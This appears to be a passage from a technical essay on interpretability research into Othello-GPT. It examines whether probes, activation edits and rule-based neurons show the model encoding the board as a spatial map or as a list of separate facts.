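The 57.5% figure overstates the saving. Two directions are enough to separate a square's three states, so a linear probe could drop a third of its weights, down to 65,536, without losing anything. The tensor product probe uses 52 × 2 = 104 directions, while 64 separate squares would need 128, so the real saving is about a fifth.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the linear probe's 192 vectors simply lie in a small space, in which case any compression method would work. They compressed the probe with singular value decomposition, which finds the best approximation to a table of numbers for a given number of directions. With 80 directions, the linear probe had about as many weights as the tensor product probe but got only 85% right. It needed 120 directions, and about 1.5 times the tensor product probe's size, to reach 99%. They conclude that the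 tensor product probe has found more structure in the vectors than the fact that they lie in a small space.

The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison favours the tensor product probe. At equal size, the plain version reads 80 directions from the stream and the tensor product probe reads 104. The plain version reads fewer because it uses 15,360 of its weights to mix its directions into 192 readings, which the tensor product probe does with 3,334. Some of the gap in accuracy must come from reading fewer directions. Lee and colleagues also trained their own probe to classify squares, whereas they made the plain version by singular value decomposition, which preserves the weights as closely as possible, whether or not those weights matter for accuracy. A plain low-rank probe trained from scratch to classify squares would be a fairer comparison, and it might do better than 85%.

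The linear probe's directions can also be recovered from the new probe. Multiplying the square and state vectors through *M* gives an "effective" weight vector for each of the 192 square-state pairs. When the square vectors have 64 numbers, these weights match those of separately trained linear probes almost perfectly, and with 56 numbers the match is still close. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that linear directions may be projections of something more structured. But with 64 numbers, one set of directions can be computed from the other, so the match there is equally consistent with the structure being a convenient way to write the directions down.

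They don't claim that the model "natively represents the board in TPR form" (TPR is short for tensor product representation), or that they have found components the network itself uses, such as a separate space for squares. When they use the probe to edit the network's representation of the board, the predicted moves change to fit, but an edit to one square could work even if the network had no shared code for squares.

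### Nearness among the square vectors

The 64 square vectors of the smaller probe have a layout. Lee and colleagues first plotted them with Isomap, a method that preserves distances measured in short hops between nearby points. The squares formed a saddle, with the rows ordered along one curve and the columns along another. The researchers then measured the layout in two ways instead of judging it by eye.

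In the first, they took each square and picked the squares with the most similar vectors, choosing as many as the square has neighbours on the board (three for a corner, five for an edge square and eight for any other). About 60% of the picked squares were true neighbours, counting diagonal ones, compared with about 11% expected from picking at random. Most of the other 40% were on the same row, column or diagonal as the original square.

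In the second, they grouped all 2,016 pairs of squares by how many rows and columns apart the two squares are. D3 and E5 are one row and two columns apart, for example, and so are B2 and A4. They then averaged the cosine similarity within each group. These averages explained 54% of the variation between individual pairs (*R*² = 0.54). They would explain all of it if the similarity depended only on how far apart the squares are in rows and columns.

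These numbers are hard to interpret without controls, and Lee and colleagues ran two. Both control probes have the same form as the real probe and reach 99% accuracy on their own data.

| Probe trained on | Source of the boards | Share of variation explained by gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's activations | Real games | 0.54 |
| Random vectors, one per square and state, added up | Real games | 0.24 |
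| Boards with every square filled at random | No game | 0.03 |

The control with randomly filled boards shows that the probe's own form does not arrange the squares in a grid. Two squares can have 63 possible combinations of row and column gaps. Averaging 2,016 meaningless numbers, one for each pair of squares, within those 63 groups would explain about 3% of their variation by chance, so a code without any layout should score 0.03.

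The control with random vectors is more instructive because it is almost a pure list. Each of the 192 facts has its own random direction, and a board is the sum of the 64 that apply. Nothing in that code relates D3 to D4, yet the probe still finds a layout, with the gaps explaining 0.24 of the variation. This is probably because the probe has to fit 64 squares into 52 numbers, and it makes the fewest mistakes by overlapping squares whose states usually agree, which are mostly neighbours. The probe would therefore score well above zero even if Othello-GPT stored the board as a plain list, so the baseline for the 0.54 is 0.24.

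The remaining difference comes from the activations, and it is evidence against the view that the directions are unrelated. But it may not all be due to how the model encodes the squares. The residual stream also carries information about earlier moves, recent flips and the next legal moves, all of which are spatially organised, and the random vectors carry none of it. The probe may use some of this information when its capacity is limited.

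How similar two square vectors are also depends partly on accidents of training. Stretching all the square vectors in one direction and undoing the stretch inside *M* changes the angles between them but leaves the predictions exactly the same. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the factorisation isn't unique. Cao and colleagues saw the effect in the state vectors, where one angle moved from 131.3° to 104.5° between training runs with the same accuracy. Lee and colleagues' comparison is still valid because the controls could vary in the same way, but a single value such as 0.54 would be more informative with the spread across several runs beside it.

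### A subject, a predicate and a place

The two halves of the probe suggest different formats. The division into squares and states resembles the division of "D4 is theirs" into a name and a predicate, which makes it a strong candidate for predication in a vector. The probe uses the same state vectors for every square, and the binding matrix determines which state goes with which square. When Lee and colleagues plotted the binding matrix for one position, the 64 squares fell into three clusters that matched the three states, except for the four centre squares, which are never empty and lay apart.

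The square vectors are a little like positions on a map because their similarity comes in degrees, whereas two names in a list are either the same or different. For example, D3's vector is more similar to D4's than to H8's.

A code can mirror the board's layout and still represent squares separately from their states, because the overlap between square vectors can depend on distance while the state vectors stay the same for every square. Making all the square vectors perpendicular would remove the layout but keep squares and states separable. So finding that squares and states are separable can't count against a map, nor can finding that nearby squares have similar vectors count against predication.

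The directions also match the board's layout only loosely. On a drawn board every nearest square is a neighbour, but in the probe two in five aren't, and the gaps between squares leave 46% of the variation unexplained. A distorted map can still work as a map, as world maps do, if its readers know how to use it. The measurements so far cover only the angles between vectors, so they don't show whether the model uses this layout.

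### Where the layout could come from

The rules of Othello could make the vectors for neighbouring squares similar even if the network doesn't treat those squares as neighbours. Every move ends with a straight, unbroken run of at least three discs of one colour: the new disc, the discs it flips, and the disc at the far end. If white plays E6 after C5 C6 D6, for instance, E4, E5 and E6 are all white, and so are C6, D6 and E6. Squares along the same row, column or diagonal therefore match unusually often. Lee and colleagues found that the vectors are most similar for nearby squares on these lines. That pattern would be expected whether the network uses a layout to find lines or has only learned which squares tend to match.

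Months of the year form a circle in the activations of many language models. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain this without assuming that the models understand the calendar. How often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them, and they prove that in word embedding models this regularity is enough to produce the circle. Similar regularities produce a smooth line for historical years and make the latitudes and longitudes of cities readable from their representations. The circle remains even after deleting every sentence in which two months occur together, because the remaining text still reflects the time of year.

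*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry and mentions saddle-shaped "Pringle" arrangements among the known results. Lee and colleagues' plot of the Othello squares is also a saddle, but the proofs don't carry over directly. They assume that the statistics stay exactly the same under some set of movements, and an Othello board has edges and a centre that is always full. Random Othello games are unchanged only by a half turn and by reflection in either long diagonal, because any other turn or reflection swaps the colours of the starting discs. Those symmetries make the relation between D3 and D4 the same as the relation between the squares they are turned or reflected onto, but they don't make D3 resemble D4. Only an approximate version of the argument, in which squares a given distance apart agree about equally often wherever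 they are, could explain the grid.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. When a network has to pack many features into few dimensions, features that are often active together can get overlapping directions. Other orderly arrangements appear even when the inputs are uncorrelated, and the paper attributes those to the network's task. The equivalent test for Othello would be to train a network on games in which neighbouring squares no longer tend to match. Lee and colleagues' randomly filled boards don't provide this test, because they removed the correlations from a control probe's data but not from the games that Othello-GPT learned from.

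Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, come closer, because they changed the games. In one experiment they trained a single network on ordinary Othello and on "Iago", which has the same rules but scrambled names for the squares, so the token for C5 in one game stands for a different square in the other. The linear probes for the two games initially had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03. They then found the rotation of the activation space that best aligns one set of probe directions with the other. After rotation the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 when they applied the same procedure to shuffled probes.

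A rotation leaves angles unchanged, so the 192 directions must be at nearly the same angles to one another in both games. The geometry therefore can't come from the names of the squares, but it need not be a grid. Any set of perpendicular vectors of equal length can be rotated onto any other such set, so a rotation would also match two lists with no layout.

In DelFlank, another of their variants, players may move next to any disc of their own, and flanked discs leave the board instead of changing colour. A network trained on both DelFlank and ordinary Othello used partly the same directions for the two games, with a similarity of about 0.67 before rotation and above 0.90 after it in most layers. If flips alone had shaped the angles, the directions for the two games would probably differ more. But a network that learns both games at once may reuse the directions from one in the other. Chawla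 and colleagues also trained separate networks on each game, and measuring nearest neighbours and gaps in those networks would show whether the layout still appears when discs never flip.

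## What do edits to the encoded board show?

To test whether Othello-GPT uses its encoded board, researchers change the encoding of one square partway through the computation, run the remaining layers, and compare the predicted moves with the legal moves on the changed board.

Take the position after C5 C6 D6 again, with white to move. White's only legal moves are C4 and E6. Suppose an experimenter edits D5 from theirs to mine:

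| | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | empty | theirs | mine |
| **D** | theirs | mine | theirs |
| **E** | mine | theirs | empty |

White now has six legal moves. C4 and E6 are still legal, and B5, D3, D7 and F5 have become legal because each has a black disc between it and D5. If the network uses the encoded state of D5, it should also predict those four moves, even though the transcript is still C5 C6 D6.

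### Two ways to edit a square

Li and colleagues edit the residual stream at the latest move with the help of their non-linear probe. They first measure how far the probe's output for D5 is from the state they want, using the cross-entropy loss, the same measure that they used to train the probe. In training, they reduced this loss by adjusting the probe's weights. For an edit they keep the probe fixed and adjust the stream *x*:

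*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*

The gradient ∂*L*/∂*x* gives the rate at which the loss *L* rises with each of the 512 numbers. A small step against the gradient, scaled by α, therefore moves the probe's reading towards "mine". After several steps they run the next layer on the edited stream, edit its output in the same way, and continue to the last layer. They also tried penalizing changes to the readings of the other 63 squares, but this didn't clearly help.

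Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with one addition per layer:

*x*′ = *x* + α*w*

Here *w* is the linear probe's weight vector for the desired state of the square. To turn a disc from theirs to mine, the edit adds the MINE vector, and to erase a disc, it adds the EMPTY vector. An earlier version, which Nanda described in the post *actually othello gpt has a linear emergent world*, multiplied the residual stream's coordinate along the square's mine–theirs direction by −*X*. With *X* = 1, this reverses the sign of one square's coordinate, just as multiplying the simplified sum of square directions by −1 reverses the sign for every square.

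### Counting the errors

Both teams take the network's *N* highest-scoring squares, where *N* is the number of legal moves on the edited board. They count as errors any illegal squares among these and any legal squares missing from them. In the example, *N* is 6. An unedited network would rank C4 and E6 first and fill the other four places with squares it rates as nearly impossible, so it could make up to eight errors.

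Since the two sets are the same size, every illegal square takes the place of a legal one, and errors come in pairs. An average of 0.10 errors therefore means that at least 95 cases in 100 had none. These are the averages, each over 1,000 cases:

| Edit | No edit | Gradient edit | Adding or subtracting a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
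| Edit after move 30 | 1.99 | | 0.11 |
| Flip a disc, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 | |
| Undo a flip | 1.69 | | 0.49 |

The unreachable boards come from Li and colleagues and the other rows from Nanda and colleagues.

The count is lenient in that it uses only the ranking of the squares, so a newly legal move counts as correct even if its probability is far below that of the other legal moves. This happened with Nanda's first edits, according to Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, a report for a University of Chicago research fellowship. Li and colleagues also compared the probabilities with an even spread over the legal moves, and the results followed a similar trend.

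The edited board above is unreachable, meaning that no legal game can produce it. Black moved last, and every move leaves an unbroken line of at least three discs of the mover's colour, but black has no such line. The network can't have memorised the right moves for boards like this, because they never occurred in training.

Nanda and colleagues applied the network's final step to the output of each earlier layer. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared before a probe could read the whole board correctly, and this happened more often as the board filled up. They suggest that the network may have shortcuts for late positions, where most empty squares are legal anyway. But edits to the board after move 30 still cut the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network doesn't rely on shortcuts alone.

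The last row concerns a different feature, whether the latest move flipped a disc, which Nanda and colleagues' probes can also detect. For this test they picked one flipped disc and subtracted its FLIPPED direction, without adding MINE or THEIRS. The opponent's flip made the disc theirs, and without it the disc would be mine, so a successful edit should change the predicted moves accordingly. Errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, a clear effect but a weaker one than editing the state directly. The network may use FLIPPED to work out the board. Alternatively, the FLIPPED direction may overlap with THEIRS, since every disc just flipped is theirs, and the edit may then work partly as an ordinary change of state.

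### Which layers matter

Li and colleagues got their best results by editing the encoded board from layer 4 through the last layer. Before layer 4, the network has not yet encoded the board reliably. When they started much later, too few layers remained to compute new moves from the edited board.

Editing one layer is often not enough, because the attention heads in later layers still read the unedited streams of earlier moves. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped C4 after the fifth layer, and the next layer flipped it back. The change lasted when they repeated the edit in later layers. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers, and they mention the "Hydra effect", in which later parts of a network compensate for damage to earlier ones. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) suggests that editing the streams of all moves at a single layer might work better,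 and notes that even Li and colleagues' one-layer edits had some effect.

Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and measured how closely the network's 60 scores matched those for the intended board. Their edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although probes read the board almost perfectly there. The edits therefore probably don't work by changing the final scores directly, since edits near the last layer would then work best. The middle layers seem to compute the moves from the encoded board.

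Baldwin's results agree with this. In a copy of the network trained on 5 million games, Baldwin replaced all 512 numbers of the stream after one layer with a vector for a different game's board. To compute it, Baldwin chose the 192 scores the probe should give for that board and applied the probe's pseudo-inverse. Across about 28,000 replacements, the network put the least probability on illegal moves when the replacement was made after layer 4 or 5. After earlier replacements, the encoded board mostly reverted to the true one, while later replacements seemed to destroy something the network needed to compute the moves.

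### Changing several squares at once

Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could change several squares at once by adding the edit for each one to the residual stream at every layer. They did this with ordinary linear probes and with their tensor product probe, which composes each reading from a square vector and a state vector. With the tensor product probe, flipping D5 from "theirs" to "mine" means subtracting the product of the D5 and "theirs" vectors and adding the product of the D5 and "mine" vectors. They tested 1,000 positions, using only target boards whose discs were all connected and whose legal moves differed from those on the original board. They counted a square as a predicted move if the model gave it a probability above 1%.

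All versions of the edit came close to zero errors, including those that changed several squares. But for each position, Lee and colleagues tried every combination of ten edit strengths. If they scored the best combination, the result shows only that suitable strengths exist for each position, not that one setting works for all. The plain linear probes did as well as the tensor product probes, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a shared code for squares over separate directions.

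Editing one square can also change others. In one of Baldwin's examples, changing A1 from white to black should not have changed the legal moves, but it also turned B2 black in the encoded board, and the network then gave too little probability to B4. Baldwin's probe vectors for neighbouring squares overlap, so adding A1's vector changes the reading for B2 by the dot product of the two squares' vectors. Baldwin leaves open whether the overlap comes from the network's own encoding or from the probe, which may have learned to use B2 as a clue to A1.

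Chawla and colleagues found that edits can work without exact directions. In their networks trained on two games at once, they edited the board in one game with directions from the other game's probe. These edits worked nearly as well as those with the game's own probe, even for DelFlank, whose directions are only moderately similar to those for ordinary Othello. A successful edit therefore shows that a direction is roughly right, but it can't confirm the precise angles between directions, which a map would depend on.

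### Does independent editing show a list?

The case for a list is that an experimenter can change one square's state and leave the rest nearly as they were, just as one can replace "D5 is theirs" with "D5 is mine" without changing the other sentences in a list. Edits to several squares can also be added in any order, and the order of sentences in a list doesn't matter either. One would expect both results if the network held 64 separate facts.

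But one can also change a single marker on a map. Replacing the T on D5 with an M leaves every other marker in place, and replacing several markers produces the same map in any order.

The toy codes for the strip D3, D4, D5 show the same thing in numbers. In code A the three directions are at right angles, and in code B the directions for neighbours overlap. Suppose D3 is mine, D4 is theirs and D5 is empty. To change D4 to mine, add twice its written direction:

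| | Before | Added | After | States read out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Code A** | (1, −1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | mine, mine, empty |
| **Code B** | (0.5, −0.5, −0.71) | (1, 1, 1.41) | (1.5, 0.5, 0.71) | mine, mine, empty |

The edit works perfectly on both codes, and the other two squares keep their states. Since the written directions are independent, this holds for any number of edits. The spillover from A1 to B2 doesn't favour a map either, because replacing a marker on a drawn board changes which discs are next to which, but not the marker on the neighbouring square.

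The edits are evidence against a code that gives each whole position its own arbitrary vector. If the network used such a code, there would be no reason to expect one vector to change D5 in the same way across thousands of positions, or the change to work on boards that can't occur. So the state of a square is a unit that the network can use in new combinations, as it would be in either a map or a list, although the separation between squares isn't perfect.

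Some successful edits are not local. Baldwin also trained a probe for whose turn it is and, when it was white's turn, added the "black to play" direction early in the network. The encoded board didn't change at once, but over the next layers the network largely rebuilt it from black's side. In one example, it gave high probability to nearly all the right moves and to two wrong ones. The network evidently uses whose turn it is to work out the labels for the whole board.

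### Do correct new moves show a map?

The opposite argument, that the encoding is a map, is based on the moves the network predicts. In the example, changing D5 should make four other squares legal, each two steps away in a different direction. On a drawn board, D5's alignment with C5 and B5 would be one of Camp's free rides. The network's predictions change in the right way after such edits, so it may seem to get these relations from a map.

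A list combined with rules predicts the same moves. Suppose the network has a rule that B5 is legal if B5 is empty, C5 is theirs and D5 is mine, and similar rules for every other line. Editing D5 then satisfies four more rules, and the network predicts the four new moves as legal. The rule must already group B5, C5 and D5, but applying it takes no spatial information. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes the network as first updating the board and then using it to predict legal moves. An edit changes the result of the first step but doesn't show how the second step finds the lines.

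The crow in the story that Beckmann and Queloz retell could call the same moves if its seeds were in 64 labelled jars in random order, as long as it had learned which jars to check for each move.

Success on unreachable boards doesn't support the argument either. The whole board is new to the network, but each rule concerns only one line, and combinations such as "empty, theirs, mine" appear in almost every training game. A network with a separate rule for each line would therefore do well on these boards.

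To find out which squares a prediction depends on, Li and colleagues edited each square of the encoded board in turn and recorded how much the probability of the network's top move fell. For the synthetic network, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. When a move flipped several discs in a line, only the nearest one mattered. This follows from the rules, because the nearest disc would still be flanked if a more distant one were the mover's own.

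When a move flipped discs on two lines, changing one line didn't rule the move out. For example, in the position after C5 C6 D6, C4 flanks C5 along the row and D4 along the column, so C4 stays legal if C5 is changed to the mover's color. The network behaves as if a move is legal when every condition holds on at least one line. A network that reads a map would do this by looking along each line, and one that reads a list would do it by checking several stored rules.

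### An edit that would tell them apart

All these edits change what is on a square. To tell the formats apart, an experiment has to test the relations between squares, which is difficult. If an experimenter exchanges the parts of the stream that encode D3 and D6, the result is the same as the stream for a board on which those squares have exchanged states. The exchange amounts to two ordinary edits, and under either format the model should predict the legal moves on that board.

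The same problem affects any edit that stays within the space of the square directions. If the directions are independent, each point in that space corresponds to exactly one set of values for the 64 squares, so an edit there can only change the states of squares. Shifting the whole board one column to the right with Lee and colleagues' row-by-column probe has this problem too, because the probe has a slot for every square and an experimenter could build the shift by listing which square goes where.

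A better test would use only rows A, B, C and F to look for a single linear operation that maps each square's direction to that of the square one column to the right. Rows D and E contain the four centre squares, which are never empty, so a shift there could create states the network has never encoded. The experimenter would then apply the operation to the part of the stream that encodes rows G and H, in positions where G8 and H8 are empty, and compare the predicted moves with the legal moves on the shifted board.

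If the network encodes the squares as a list with unrelated directions, the 28 pairs from the first four rows contain no information about where G3 should go. With directions at right angles, the smallest operation that fits those pairs would erase rows G and H. If the code has a common way of representing "one column to the right", the operation should move G3's disc to G4, and the network's predicted moves should change to match. The experimenter would need to repeat the test on a code made of random vectors, as Lee and colleagues did for their probe, to check how much of the result comes from the method.

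Success would show that the code has a regular layout, but the later layers might still read the shifted board one square at a time. To test whether they use the layout, one could change the angles between directions in a dimension that the probes ignore, as in the earlier example with code B. On the edited board at the start of this section, D4 is theirs, D5 is mine and D3 is empty, so D2 is illegal. If an edit made the directions for D2 and D4 overlap, a network that used the angles to decide which squares touch might treat D2 as next to D4 and predict it as a legal move.

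An unchanged prediction would prove less. Baldwin's replacements are weak evidence that the later layers don't need the extra dimension. The replacement vectors, built from the probe's pseudo-inverse, have no component in the dimensions the probe ignores, yet the network could still largely tell legal moves from illegal ones. So if the network uses a layout, the relevant angles probably lie mostly within the space the probes read.

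No published experiment on Othello-GPT appears to have made either edit. Lee and colleagues edit only the states of squares, and they leave to future work how their factors relate to the network's own mechanisms. Chawla and colleagues came closest, with the network they trained on both ordinary Othello and Iago, the version with scrambled names for the squares. They ran the same games through the network in both notations and found the single rotation of the 512-dimensional space that best turned the Othello activations into the Iago ones. They then gave the network an ordinary Othello game, rotated the stream at one layer, and checked whether the network predicted the matching moves in Iago's notation.

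A score of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than treating all moves as equally likely. Without the rotation the network scored −2.9, and with it the score was close to 1 at every layer except the eighth. One operation therefore converted the entire board from one code to the other. But the squares that touched before the rotation still touched after it, and only their names changed, so the experiment could also succeed if both codes were lists of unrelated facts.

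## Does the model read spatial relations off the code or match stored patterns?

The squares C3, D3 and E3 lie one below another in column 3. If C3 is empty, D3 is theirs and E3 is mine, C3 is a legal move. Othello-GPT nearly always predicts such moves correctly, so something in the network must link these three squares. The link could be in the board code, as on a map, where the step from C3 to D3 also leads from D3 to E3. Or it could be in the weights, as one of many stored patterns, which groups C3, D3 and E3 without recording where they are.

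### Two ways to find a line

A single neuron can hold such an entry. Suppose its weights are the sum of three read-out vectors, for C3 being empty, D3 being theirs and E3 being mine, and each gives 1 if its fact holds and 0 if it doesn't. The total is 3 when all three facts hold and at most 2 otherwise, so with a threshold of 2.5 the neuron is active only when this line makes C3 legal. It can then raise the score for C3.

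This calculation doesn't use the fact that D3 lies between C3 and E3. A neuron for "C3 empty, F7 theirs, A1 mine" would be just as easy to build, but nothing in training would favor one, because that combination doesn't help predict moves. If the network works this way, it encodes the board's geometry only in which triples of squares it has neurons for.

A transformer could also store "one row down" once, using attention heads. A head applies the same linear operation to everything it copies. If that operation mapped each square's direction to a direction for the square above, the head would add a copy of the board to the stream, shifted up one row. Another head could add a copy shifted up two rows. A neuron could then check whether C3 is legal by comparing the three copies at C3's position, and neurons for other squares could do the same at theirs. In Othello-GPT, each shift would take at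 least two heads, because a head carries only 64 numbers and the states of 64 squares need 128. The heads that researchers have described do other things, such as collecting earlier moves or copying partly computed boards.

### Counting the lines

The rulebook has to fit in the network. From A1, a player can flank between one and six discs along the row, and the same down the column and along the diagonal, which makes 18 lines. In general, if there are *k* squares between the new disc and the edge in some direction, that direction has *k* − 1 lines. Adding these up for all 64 squares gives 1,036. The four centre squares account for 76 of them, and nobody ever moves there, so 960 remain:

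| Discs flanked | Lines on the whole board | Starting on a centre square | Starting on a playable square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 336 | 32 | 304 |
| 2 | 260 | 32 | 228 |
| 3 | 192 | 12 | 180 |
| 4 | 132 | 0 | 132 |
| 5 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 6 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| **Total** | **1,036** | **76** | **960** |

Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons in each of its eight layers, or 16,384 in all. That is about 17 neurons per line, so the model could easily fit a separate rule for each line.

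One neuron per square would not be enough, because C3 is legal if any one of its lines works, and a single threshold can't test for that. Suppose a neuron gives a weight of 1 to each of "D3 theirs", "E3 mine", "C4 theirs" and "C5 mine". If C4 is theirs and C5 is mine, C3 is legal and the neuron scores 2. But it also scores 2 if D3 and C4 are both theirs and E3 and C5 are empty, in which case C3 may be illegal. Different lines therefore need different neurons, or some more elaborate arrangement.

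The count shows that a rulebook is possible, but it doesn't favour a list over a map, because a network that used neurons to read a map would also need hundreds of them.

Comparing the weights of different neurons is of limited help. Suppose the neuron for C4, D4 and E4 turned out to be a copy of the one for C3, D3 and E3, moved over by one column. The model might be applying one shared rule to both lines, but the rules of Othello are the same on both, so training would push two unrelated neurons towards the same form anyway.

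### Neurons that follow rules

In 2024 Jennifer Lin and others argued on an online forum that Othello-GPT uses a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each concern a few squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, which extends their work, gives the example of a neuron in the second layer. If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, this neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as theirs.

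The rule is right when the disc on A4 flanks B4 and C4 against D4. But it doesn't depend on who held those squares before the move. If B4 already belonged to the player who moved, the move flips nothing in that column, yet the neuron may still push C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when they are "mine". Later layers have to correct the error. The neuron approximates what usually happens after a move on A4 rather than implementing the full flipping rule.

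To find such neurons automatically, the experimenters fitted a decision tree to each one. A decision tree predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. The questions could cover the state of any square, the square of the latest move, and the discs that move flipped. The experimenters trained the trees on 6,000 games and allowed at most four questions in a row. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45%). Weighted sums of the same facts did worse, as did a standard algorithm for learning rules.

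The trees limit what this method can find. A line with one flanked disc has three conditions, and a line with two has four. The longer lines, 428 of the 960, have at least five. A neuron that responded perfectly to one of these longer lines could still look only partly rule-based. The experimenters mention this limit and add that some computations may be spread over groups of neurons.

The method also can't distinguish a list from a map. Each of its questions is about a single square, so every description it produces is a rule over separate facts. The tree would describe a neuron that read three neighbouring places on a map the same way as one that read three items from a list.

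To test whether the rules matter, the experimenters replaced the well-described neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. Its performance fell sharply when they removed the same neurons or fixed each at its average activity, especially in the sixth and seventh layers. The trees therefore capture much of what these neurons contribute.

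A finer test concerned single lines. For each of the 60 playable squares, the experimenters chose two lines of three squares that make it legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They set the neurons that respond to one line to zero, in positions where that line was present and the other was not. As a control, they removed the same neurons in positions where only the other line was present. The table gives the average results, first for all squares and then without the 12 playable squares of the middle 4 × 4 block:

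| Effect on the move's probability | All 60 squares: target line | All 60 squares: other line | Outer 48: target line | Outer 48: other line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its old value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Falls below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The headline five- to tenfold difference appears only in the last two rows for the outer squares. The average drop is about twice as large for the target line as for the other.

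The neurons for one line affect how the model handles that line more than how it handles another line through the same square. In terms Blumson takes from Evans, handling each line is to some extent a separate ability, so damaging one need not destroy the others. We would expect this if the model used a rulebook, but separate components that read a map could also fail one at a time.

The separation is far from complete. In about 70% of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability after the neurons for its line were removed. In some of these positions, a third line may also have made the move legal, since the experimenters describe excluding only the control line. The trees may also have missed some of the neurons involved. The experimenters conclude that the network has other ways of predicting the move.

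The damage to the other line has a likely explanation too. The extracted rules have the form "this pattern, or that one, or a third", so one neuron may serve several lines that lead to the same move. These neurons seem to be organised by the move they promote. A neuron that detected the same shape all over the board would be better evidence for a map, but a network that must score each square separately may have little need for such a neuron.

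### Moves settled before the board

Nanda and colleagues compared the network's legal moves with its board layer by layer, counting the board as right only if all 64 squares were. From about move 30 onwards, the moves were often right at an earlier layer than the board. If the network worked out the moves only from its finished board, the board would have to be right first.

This could mean that the test was too strict, since a move depends on only a few squares. Nanda and colleagues therefore tried two looser standards, one requiring only 90% of the squares to be right and the other requiring only the squares that make the legal moves legal. The moves still came first in some late positions.

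The shortcut of favouring every empty square might explain much of this, since most empty squares are legal moves late in the game. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may combine emptiness with other simple features, such as whether a square is on the border or has the player's own discs around it.

Such a shortcut wouldn't use lines at all, so it supports neither a map nor a rulebook of 960 entries, though it does support the broader claim that the network relies on whatever regularities help. Nanda and colleagues also found that their probes become less accurate late in the game. The network may leave the board incomplete because it has easier ways to find the moves, or it may use those ways because it fails to complete the board.

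Because edits to single squares still change the predicted moves late in the game, Nanda and colleagues propose that the network has several circuits for the same task. Alternatively, the early layers may make a rough prediction that later layers refine using the board.

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, also find general features in the early layers. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a small number of active features, and report that these layers capture fixed attributes such as the board's edges, while deeper layers reflect how the discs change. Edges are spatial, but a network could group the edge squares without representing the board's layout, because those squares tend to fill up late in random games.

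### Directions for broken rules

Othello-GPT trained only on legal games, so its activations after an illegal move give a hint of how it stores the rules. Cao and colleagues took positions from 800 games and replaced the player's move with an illegal one. Some illegal moves were on occupied squares, some flanked nothing, and some would have been legal only for the opponent. The legal and illegal versions of a game differed only in this move, so a probe could not succeed by recognising the opening.

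A linear probe on the stream after the sixth layer distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. A second probe, which also classified which rule was broken, was 78% accurate, against 25% for guessing. The directions for "legal" and "illegal" were nearly opposite (cosine similarity −0.83). Moves on occupied squares were the hardest to identify, although they are the easiest to spot in a transcript because the square's name appears twice.

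Each probe used the same weights for moves all over the board, but this doesn't establish a shared notion of flanking, which would fit a map better than hundreds of separate rules would. A list can produce the same result because the network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped, and a weighted sum can add those 64 readings. The total is at least 1 after any legal move and should be 0 after a move that flanks nothing. A single direction for "flanks nothing" could therefore be the sum of 64 separate facts about flips.

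Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without labelled examples. They measured the distance between the streams at successive moves, *d*ₜ = ‖*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁‖, and compared it with the usual distance at that point in legal games. They scored each move by comparing the four distances starting at that move with the four before it, because distances tend to be smaller than usual from an illegal move onwards. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, and about 76% of the time when the illegal move flanked no discs. The best of their sparse autoencoders raised the overall figure to about 75%.

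These are correlations. Cao and colleagues have not tested whether pushing the stream along a rule-violation direction changes the network's behaviour, and leave that to later work. A network that only has to predict legal moves may not need a record of rule violations.

### Which boards the network treats alike

A network that uses stored patterns might group boards by the moves they allow rather than by how the discs are arranged. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keyon Vafa and others that looked for world models through a model's inductive bias, the way it extends what it has learned to new cases. Vafa and his colleagues found that sequence models tend to group states that permit the same next moves.

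In Othello, different boards can have the same legal moves as early as the first move. If black opens with C5, white can reply C4, C6 or E6. White has the same three replies if black opens with D6, but the two boards differ on two squares. If white then plays C6 in both games, black's legal moves differ. After C5 C6, black can play C7 but not B6, and after D6 C6, black can play B6 but not C7. A network that couldn't distinguish the two openings would make mistakes at this point.

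Othello-GPT could treat the two boards alike when it predicts white's reply and still separate them on the next turn, because it works through the moves again for each prediction. Probes for single squares show that it doesn't merge such boards completely. But if boards with similar legal moves have similar residual streams, part of any apparent layout measured in the code may reflect what players can do next.

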